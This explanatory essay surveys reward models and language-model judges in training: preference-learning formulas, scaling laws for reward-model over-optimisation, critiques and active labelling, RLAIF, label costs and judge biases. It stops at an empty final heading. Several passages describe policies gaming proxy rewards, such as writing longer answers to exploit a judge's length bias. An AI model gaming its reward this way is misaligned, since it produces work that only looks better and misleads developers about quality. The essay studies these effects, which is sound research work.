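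At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the faster pace of model development to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* summarises his interview with the *Financial Times*. The October report had found no significant speed-up, but Google had released more models since then, so the pace may have changed. However, Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made a similar claim in the same week as the October report. The October figures are better evidence for the period they cover.

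The strongest published estimate of an acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined the company's internal data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that Anthropic's capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and that METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other resources could explain much of it.

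The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) proposes another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has continued since that year. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to have helped much. Large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning may have caused both that change and Anthropic's jump about a year later. Such training depends heavily on answers that programs can check quickly. If this explanation is right, fast evaluation sped up progress at both companies by making long training runs possible rather than by automating researchers' work. The argument rests on the timing of two changes in sparse data, so it is only a plausible alternative to METR's reading.

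None of these measurements isolates the effect of evaluation speed. To do that, a laboratory would have to run similar projects with fast and slow judges while keeping staff, computing and agents the same. Until one does, the best guide is which steps still take people's time. DeepMind's staff still choose research directions, design experiments and work out why training runs go wrong. OpenAI's agents also need people to check their work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

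Better automatic judges could take over part of this checking. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that unreliable evaluators hold back every kind of self-improving system it examined. The survey treats choosing what is worth evaluating as a separate problem. A laboratory could score a thousand experiments overnight and still spend months on an unimportant question.

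## Reward models: stretching a few human labels over many outputs

A reward model reduces the cost of human judgement and the wait for it, because people need to judge only a small sample of the policy's outputs. Developers of language models still use the basic design that Christiano and colleagues tested on Atari games and simulated robots in 2017.

### From short clips to a reward

The team wanted a policy to learn each task without seeing the task's true score. While the policy trained on the reward model's predictions, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its recent behaviour. They chose the better clip, called a tie or marked the pair as impossible to compare.

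People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their judging time grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range.

The reward model gives every step of the game or simulation a number, and a clip's score is the sum over its steps. To learn from human choices, the team had to turn two scores into a prediction about which clip a person would pick. They used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

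probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing a penalty, or loss, for each comparison:

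loss = −log(predicted probability of the choice the person made)

If the reward model gives clip A a 73% chance of being picked, the loss is 0.31 when the contractor picks A and 1.31 when the contractor picks B. Training changes the scores more when the loss is larger. A tie counts as half a pick for each clip, and the team discarded pairs that the contractor couldn't compare. Over many comparisons, steps that tend to appear in the picked clips gain higher scores.

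People sometimes press the wrong button, and the plain formula copes badly with that. If A leads by 10, the formula gives B a chance of about one in 22,000, so a single slip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the scores. The team therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time:

adjusted probability = 0.9 × Bradley-Terry probability + 0.05

Every choice then has a probability of at least 5%, which limits the loss to about 3. The 10% was an assumption, not a measured error rate.

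To decide which pairs to show contractors, the team trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and each reward model predicted the winners. Contractors saw the pairs on which the three predictions varied most, because a label adds little information when the predictions already match. In tests with program-generated labels, this method lowered performance on some tasks compared with choosing pairs at random.

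Each robotics task took 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500. At a few seconds per comparison, the human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. With 700 labels, the simulated robots did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Results on Atari varied more. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than the true score. A policy exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but contractors also favoured clips in which it came closer to overtaking one.

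The team also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no scoring program. Computing and labelling were already similarly expensive, with an Atari run costing about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

One version of the abstract puts the share of the policy's behaviour that people judged at less than 1%, while the version that Christiano and colleagues published in the conference proceedings puts it at about 0.1%. The appendix supports the higher figure for Atari, where 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a run, or 0.55%. The lower figure fits a looser statement in the paper's conclusion that the method reduces the need for human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude. Neither abstract includes the calculation behind its figure, so "under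 1%" is safer to quote.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In those Atari runs, more than 99% of the behaviour was rewarded using predictions that nobody checked. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised against such predictions before they fail. Collecting enough human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

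They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(probability of an output under the new policy ÷ its probability under the starting policy)

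The average is over the new policy's outputs, and KL is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of KL and found that two simple curves fitted their results:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting policy at zero. The constant a describes how much true quality optimisation gains with distance, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce quality as distance grows. The team estimated a and b from the data separately for each method.

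The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = a ÷ 2b and falls back to the starting quality at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Larger policies started at a higher quality but peaked at about the same distance. A KL penalty, like the one in OpenAI's summarisation project, had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not raise true quality at any given distance, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

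Random error alone would not explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Picking high scores then partly picks lucky noise, so true quality rises by only a share of the increase in the score:

share = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. But quality keeps rising however hard the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better across the range that labellers saw, so the proxy may favour length far beyond the point where it helps.

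Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference labels.

### More labels and fresher labels

Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever their size. Above that, they all improved with more data. Quadrupling the number of labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not.

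The benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model of the problem that the gain in true quality is at most about

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(p × M))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread of quality among possible outputs, and p is the share of those outputs that would suitably answer a given prompt. The formula resembles the result that the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 × log N) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. M limits how many outputs a developer can tell apart, and K limits how strongly the policy can favour the best ones.

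A developer should therefore increase K in step with log(p × M), because a smaller K wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of labels raises the suitable K by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. For their smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The pattern held, with a slightly worse fit, when noise changed a third of the labels. The team used best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning on stored answers. They left human labels and real policy training for later work.

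Their theory also assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label before learning anything about their quality. Labels collected during training can do better because they cover the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each stage covers a distance of d ÷ k, and the stages together give

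R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

With k stages, fresh labels therefore add b × d × log k. Two stages add 0.69 × b × d, four add 1.39 × b × d and eight add 2.08 × b × d, so each doubling of the number of stages brings the same benefit. The estimate, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across stages. The formula must break down when the stages become very short. In this estimate, fresh labels do not reduce the losses from random noise, because those losses affect a and not b.

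### Learning from written critiques

A preference label records only which of two outputs the rater preferred. An expert who writes a critique also explains why, which might teach a reward model more per judgement. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using two tasks that have no answer key. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each.

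The "expert" was a stronger language model, not a person. Claude Opus 4.1 judged the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 the research plans, writing a critique of each output and scoring it from 0 to 100. Rewards during training came from a proxy based on the same model as the policy. Ye and Benton repeated four steps:

1. Train the policy against the proxy.
2. Stop when the expert's scores start to fall or, with the more robust proxies, after a fixed number of steps.
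3. Collect the expert's critiques of the policy's latest outputs.
4. Use the critiques to update the proxy, then resume training.

To find the best achievable result, they also trained policies directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured each cheaper method by the share of that improvement it achieved:

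share recovered = improvement with the proxy ÷ improvement with the expert's own scores

In one set of experiments, the team updated only the proxy's instructions, a technique known as in-context learning. Opus wrote each rubric based on ten graded outputs, and the team tested up to 20 rubrics against the expert's scores and averaged the results of the best three. For stories, this recovered 35% of the improvement with about 3,000 expert judgements, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. The team used most of those judgements to compare rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Later updates added little. For research plans, the rubrics worked no better than the expert's original instructions.

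Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, worked much better. The proxy learnt to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores.

| Proxy | Stories: share recovered | Research plans: share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
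| Fine-tuned, most critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The version with the fewest critiques started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. Ye and Benton could not start with far fewer, because fine-tuning the story proxy on a small batch initially lowered its agreement with the expert. A human expert who took ten minutes per critique would need 500 hours for the first 3,000.

A proxy trained on scores without critiques was much weaker. Ye and Benton trained one on as many judgements as their largest fine-tuned version, but kept only the numbers. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update, whereas the proxy trained on full critiques remained useful for several hundred steps. In a further test, a proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. But the scores-only proxy produced a number directly, while the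 others wrote out their reasoning first, which may explain part of their advantage.

The experiments also support collecting fresh feedback. Ye and Benton restarted training on stories using the proxies saved from each round. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full improvement, but the first-round proxy, which had learnt only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. The later proxies had also learnt from more critiques, so fresh feedback may not fully explain the difference.

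The savings could be smaller with human experts. Opus changed its score by about four or five points when it graded the same story again, while the experts in EuroExec often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Opus also graded the final results, so the percentages show how well a proxy can reproduce Opus's judgment of fiction, including any flaws. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

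### Choosing which outputs people should label

A developer who can afford only a few labels might try to choose the most useful outputs to judge, which is known as active learning. Ye and Benton compared random selection with picking the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and with picking those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method made the proxy agree with the expert more than random selection did. Two sets of instructions based on the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did on average. But Ye and Benton tried this only with instructions, which can use about ten examples at a time, so selection might still matter when a reward model learns from thousands.

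A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind gave a better result. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using simulated human choices, which came from a larger reward model trained on real feedback. Gemma wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The team attached 100 small networks to the reward model, and each predicted the winner of every possible pair. The system requested a label for the pair on which their predictions varied most. For one question about a sentence's sentiment, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

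With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a conventional one that used 200,000 choices between the starting policy's responses. The tenfold reduction reflects both how the new method chose pairs and its updates to the policy and reward model after every 64 prompts. A version that updated just as often but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional method. The team's projected 1,000-fold reduction at a million choices comes from extending the fitted curves well beyond the data.

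Selection helped less in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of models with up to seven billion parameters. The researchers chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in reward. They used the labels to train the policy directly, without a separate reward model, and found almost no gain over random pairs. Selection did help a fragile two-billion-parameter model. With two of the automatic judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks barely changed when the pairs were selected, but fell by an average of about 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with the other when they were random, because some runs collapsed.

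Selection also made each cycle of labelling and updating take about 20 times as long. This slowdown is a serious drawback when a program supplies the labels instantly, but it matters less when people supply them. In the earlier example, with two hours of computing and a week of human judging, a 20-fold increase in computing would lengthen each round from 170 hours to about 208. The delay could be worth it if selection greatly reduced the number of labels.

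Researchers also disagree about what makes a pair useful. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, favour near-ties. Suppose a reward model estimates that A beats B by 3 points, give or take 2, and that C beats D by 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but A wins throughout its range. In the second, either C or D could win, so a label for that pair is more useful. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead looked for pairs in which one answer was probably much better. Their labels came from a language model, and they matched or beat fixed selection rules with as little as a sixth of the labels.

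Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, including close ones, while Melikidze and colleagues want examples that teach a model well, which those with a clear contrast can do. Near-ties are also harder for people to judge. If C's true score is 0.2 higher than D's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose C only 55% of the time, so a single label is weak evidence and the developer may have to pay for several.

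Another option is to ask people only about labels that are likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label every pair and trained a reward model on the results. Labels that the reward model's scores contradicted or barely supported were more likely to be wrong. The team sent people a selection of these pairs, automatically reversed the labels that the scores contradicted most strongly, and repeated the process. On two standard datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of Reddit summaries, they matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a similar method without people, in which a reward model that takes little compute to run scores most pairs and a stronger language model judges only the uncertain ones.

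## Language models as judges

RLTHF still relied on people to correct some of the language model's labels. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) takes all the labels, or the rewards themselves, from a judge model.

Anthropic introduced the method and its name in a 2022 paper, *Constitutional AI*. As Lambert describes it, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, on matters such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence. A language model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and developers train it to imitate the rewritten versions. A language model also reads pairs of answers and picks the better one in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle, and developers use these choices to train a reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, point out that Anthropic's reward model was trained on a mixture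 of human and AI labels. The 2022 paper therefore left open whether AI labels could replace human ones.

### From a prompt to a preference label

Lee and colleagues at Google used the company's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of summaries from OpenAI's summarisation project. Their prompt contained instructions, a Reddit post and two numbered summaries, and ended with "Preferred Summary=". A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the team read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. The resulting label shows which summary the model preferred and how close the decision was. For example, if "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.20, the label is 0.75 for the first summary and 0.25 for the second.

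To have the judge reason before choosing, the team first prompted it to explain which summary was better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then added the explanation to the prompt and read the two probabilities as before.

The order of the summaries also affects the result, an effect called position bias. The team ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If summary A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.65. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, almost always the first. The smallest did so in 56%, almost always the second. Averaging stops the order from favouring either summary, but if the model's scores depend only on position, the label doesn't show which summary is better. For example, if the model gives 0.8 to whichever summary comes first, both end up with 0.5.

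The largest model agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs with detailed instructions and reasoning, compared with 76.1% with a brief instruction and no reasoning. The size of the judge mattered more, as the smallest model agreed on only 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs. This comparison probably favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident.

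### Training a reward model or scoring directly

In the usual form of RLAIF, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs and the developer trains a reward model on the results. Suppose the judge's label gives A a probability q of being better, and the reward model predicts a probability p. The loss is

loss = −q × log p − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when the reward model's predicted probability equals the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 0.65 therefore trains the reward model toward a score gap of about 0.6 between the two responses, and a label of 0.95 toward a gap of about 2.9.

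In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each rollout during training, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge assigns a probability of 20% to 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 7.1. The team then rescaled the scores to between −1 and 1.

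The direct form has no reward model to go out of date as the policy changes, but the developer must run the judge on every rollout. To limit compute, the team used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. People preferred the resulting summaries in 60% of comparisons with those from a policy whose reward model was trained on the same small judge's labels. The figure was 56% after correcting for length.

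### AI labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task they trained one reward model on existing human labels and another on labels that the largest PaLM 2 model gave the same dataset. They used each reward model to train a policy based on the smallest PaLM 2 model. Three human raters assessed each item in the final comparison.

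| Human judgement | RLHF | RLAIF | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% | – |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% | – |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% | – |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% | – |
| Reply in harmless dialogue rated harmless | 76% | 88% | 64% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they chose RLAIF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Neither result differed significantly from an even split. On harmlessness, RLAIF's lead was statistically significant, although the judge had agreed with the human labels on only about 70% of pairs. A refusal counts as harmless even when it is unhelpful, so the harmless rate doesn't show whether the safer policy was equally useful.

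This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels on existing pairs of short texts. Other models wrote those pairs, so the experiment did not compare AI labels with fresh human judgements of the policy's own outputs, which had proved valuable in earlier experiments.

The reward models trained on human labels predicted further human labels more accurately than those trained on AI labels (79.3% against 74.2% on summaries), but people liked the resulting policies equally. Another test compared AI labels produced with two different prompts. One reward model reached 77.9% accuracy and the other 74.2%, yet the policy trained with the less accurate model won 59% of direct comparisons between their summaries. Agreement with stored human labels is therefore an unreliable way to choose between judges for training.

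The judge did not have to be larger than the policy. With the smallest PaLM 2 model as judge, people still preferred the trained summariser to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% with the large judge. For helpful dialogue, the team used direct RLAIF with the same model as judge and starting policy. People preferred the trained version 66% of the time, so a model can improve by learning from its own judgements, at least over one short training run.

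Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit. A summariser trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The team suggested that AI labels might still help if developers used far more of them, or trained on them first and then collected human labels on the improved model's outputs.

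### The price of a label

The earlier comparison of $0.06 for an AI label with $0.67 for a human one comes from Lee and colleagues, who used list prices from September 2023. For the Reddit summaries, the prompt averaged 830 tokens and the judge's explanation 61, and each pair needed two runs. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, so a label cost

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057

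Google Cloud's human labelling service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives

304 ÷ 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

The human label cost nearly 12 times as much. For 100,000 labels, the bills would be about $67,000 and $5,700.

The estimate leaves out the cost of training raters, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the judge. The set-up also required human labels, because the team chose its prompts by testing them on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task. At $0.67 each, those labels would add between $2,000 and $2,700 per task. The calculation also uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and treats human and AI labels as equally good.

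AI labels have since become much cheaper. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25. For the same numbers of tokens, a label would cost about $0.0008 with Gemini and $0.011 with Opus. But longer reasoning can cancel the saving. If Opus wrote 1,000 tokens before each verdict instead of 61, a label would again cost about $0.06.

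Human labels have not become cheaper in the same way. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of one from a model such as GPT-4o at less than $0.01. That makes the human label at least 100 times as expensive, although the human prices are probably for harder tasks than comparing two Reddit summaries.

### Position, length and self-preference

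Labels from a language model are cheap but can be poor. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also measured several biases, including a tendency to favor an answer because of its position. When models judged two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

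To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These are old models, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still found position, length and self-preference biases in recent judges that can read images as well as text. The judges were more vulnerable to length than to position.

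Length bias is also a greater danger in training than order bias. A policy can't control the order in which a judge reads two answers, and the developer can cancel the effect of order by having the judge read them both ways. But the policy can learn to write longer answers, and swapping the order doesn't remove the judge's preference for them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that policies may learn to exploit such biases instead of writing better responses.

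Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's own answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the data were too limited to establish a general bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that use tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real differences in quality. It also reviews studies that find judges favour models from their own family or models that behave similarly.

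This bias matters most when a judge compares different companies' models. During training, all the rollouts come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for the judge's own model raises every score equally and cancels out when the algorithm compares them. But a preference for familiar wording would favor the rollouts closest to the judge's usual style, which could gradually make the policy write more like the judge.

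### Learning from the judge's own answers

A strong model that can recognise good answers can often write them too, so a developer could train the policy to imitate the judge instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this alternative in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024). Many popular training recipes at the time taught a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it further on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step generally improved results by more than 10 percentage points.

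Sharma and colleagues found that training only on GPT-4's answers worked as well as, or better than, training on weaker answers to the same prompts and then on AI feedback. Once a model had learnt from GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's preferences brought little further gain. The pattern was similar with Claude. In the two-step method, the feedback had mostly made up for the weak examples used in the first step.

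The evaluation should have favoured AI feedback, because the same model supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers. Training by imitation was still competitive. But no people assessed the results, so the experiment measured success by the judge model's standards, including its biases.

Given this finding, imitating the large judge's own summaries might have produced part of the summarisation gain that Lee and colleagues reported from RLAIF. Their starting summariser had learnt from Reddit users' summaries, and they did not compare RLAIF with this simpler method. Imitation cannot explain the improvement in helpful dialogue when the judge and starting policy were the same model, because there was no stronger model to imitate.

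Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a language model may need more computing to compare two long answers than to write one, because it has to read both first. Imitation is therefore a sensible alternative when a stronger model is available to write the examples, but it offers less to a developer whose model is already as good as any available teacher.

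### Corrections and evidence that judges miss

Users sometimes notice errors that a judge overlooks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, created 2,000 flawed answers by adding small errors to a strong model's responses. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. A second model then revised each answer twice, once with simulated user feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without it. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples of feedback from real conversations.

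In the real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviser, and from 26% to 53% with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The researchers then selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the two versions. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Because the judge could also declare a tie, these figures are not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

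The real-conversation figures are uncertain because another judge model decided which problems had been fixed, and its decisions matched human checks poorly. Cohen's kappa was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The results for artificial errors are firmer because agreement with human checks was 0.81. When only one answer had fixed the artificial error, Gemini Pro preferred that answer in 55% of Gemini Flash's cases and 81% of Qwen's. When shown an original answer beside a corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could usually spot an error when little else differed, but often missed one when the answers also differed in style and structure. The cases that Gemini Flash could not fix alone were probably harder too.

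Judges and revisers also tended to fail on the same cases. Gemini Flash correctly judged Qwen's revisions 88% of the time when Qwen could fix the underlying error without help, but 72% of the time when Qwen needed feedback. A developer who uses a similar model as a judge may therefore conclude that user feedback is useless in the cases where it adds something new.

Other errors are impossible to identify from the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho describe an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that its sources did not say. A judge that saw only this answer found no error in three attempts. When the researchers also showed it the source passages, it found a price range in them that the assistant had missed.

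Three language models judged 1,100 claims that people had already checked against documents. Without the documents, the models' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on correct and incorrect claims, was between 0.565 and 0.587. Guessing would score 0.5. With the documents, balanced accuracy rose to between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing documents.

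A reference answer can be a poor substitute for the source. When the same team asked a judge to find errors in news summaries, its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with a human-written reference summary and 0.618 with both. The judge wrongly objected to true statements that the reference omitted. But for questions with one correct answer, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Most of the team's numerical predictions failed, so their broader theory has weak support, but these comparisons don't depend on that theory.

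Some judges can gather evidence by running code, inspecting files or searching for documents. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that these systems brought uneven gains on tests of agreement with human preferences. Such tests may understate the systems' value, because a person who prefers a fluent answer may not have checked its facts.

### How a judge compares with experts

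Arnal and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, to grade the same long business answers that experts graded in EuroExec. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, but its scores were further apart. On the five-point scale, the experts gave the best model 4.14 and the worst 3.04, while the judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. On the checklist of requirements, the judge was stricter than the experts with all six models. It graded the worst model's answers as meeting 27% of the requirements, while the experts put the figure at 38%.

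A developer could therefore use this judge to choose the best of these models but not to decide whether an answer meets a professional standard. If an answer had to meet 60% of the requirements to pass, the judge would fail some answers that experts would accept.

The judge's rankings nevertheless matched an individual expert's better than two experts' rankings matched each other, with a Kendall's τ of 0.47 against 0.34. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the judge's exaggerated scores. Stretching a scale cannot change τ, which depends only on the order, but a judge that ranks more consistently than people can produce the same pattern. Suppose every pair of answers has a true order, and two raters make independent mistakes, with probabilities p and r of getting a pair right. Their expected agreement is

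τ = (2p − 1) × (2r − 1)

In a simple model, two experts with a τ of 0.34 would each be right about 79% of the time, and the judge, whose τ with an expert is 0.47, would be right about 90% of the time. The model ignores ties and differences in difficulty, and it assumes that experts never have good reasons to disagree. It would also overstate the judge's accuracy if the judge and the experts shared a bias, such as favouring polished presentation, and agreement with people alone is not enough to tell whether the judge is more accurate or shares their mistakes.

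### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise in human labels is easy to find, including in EuroExec, but the claim that they have low bias is harder to defend. In Lee and colleagues' summaries, correcting for length reduced people's preference for both trained policies by 12 percentage points. Human raters and language models can share a bias, so replacing one with the other won't necessarily remove it.

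Majority votes made the human labels in OpenAI's summarisation project more accurate, but a similar method did not help the language model judge tested by Lee and colleagues. They sampled several explanations for each pair of outputs and averaged the resulting labels. The judge agreed with people less often than when it gave a single explanation made from the most probable tokens, perhaps because random sampling produced worse reasoning. Using 16 samples instead of four changed agreement by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This suggests that most of the judge's errors were not random, because averaging more samples should have reduced random errors.

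The balance between noise and bias affects which label is the better buy. Suppose a developer uses n labels to estimate how much better one policy is than another. The average squared error is

error = bias² + variance ÷ n

In an invented example, human labels have a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 1, while an AI judge's labels have a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.25. At the 2023 prices, $6.70 buys ten human labels, with a mean squared error of 0.11, or about 117 AI labels, with a lower error of 0.092. With $67, the human labels are more accurate. Their error falls to 0.02, while the AI error stays at about 0.09 because more labels cannot reduce the judge's bias. A developer can also use some human labels to estimate and correct that bias.

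This fits Lambert's advice to start with AI feedback and expect to add human feedback as a project grows. He reports that companies still see human data as a major technical advantage, although no published study has established the best mix of human and AI feedback across a wide range of tasks.

### Which judgements to hand over

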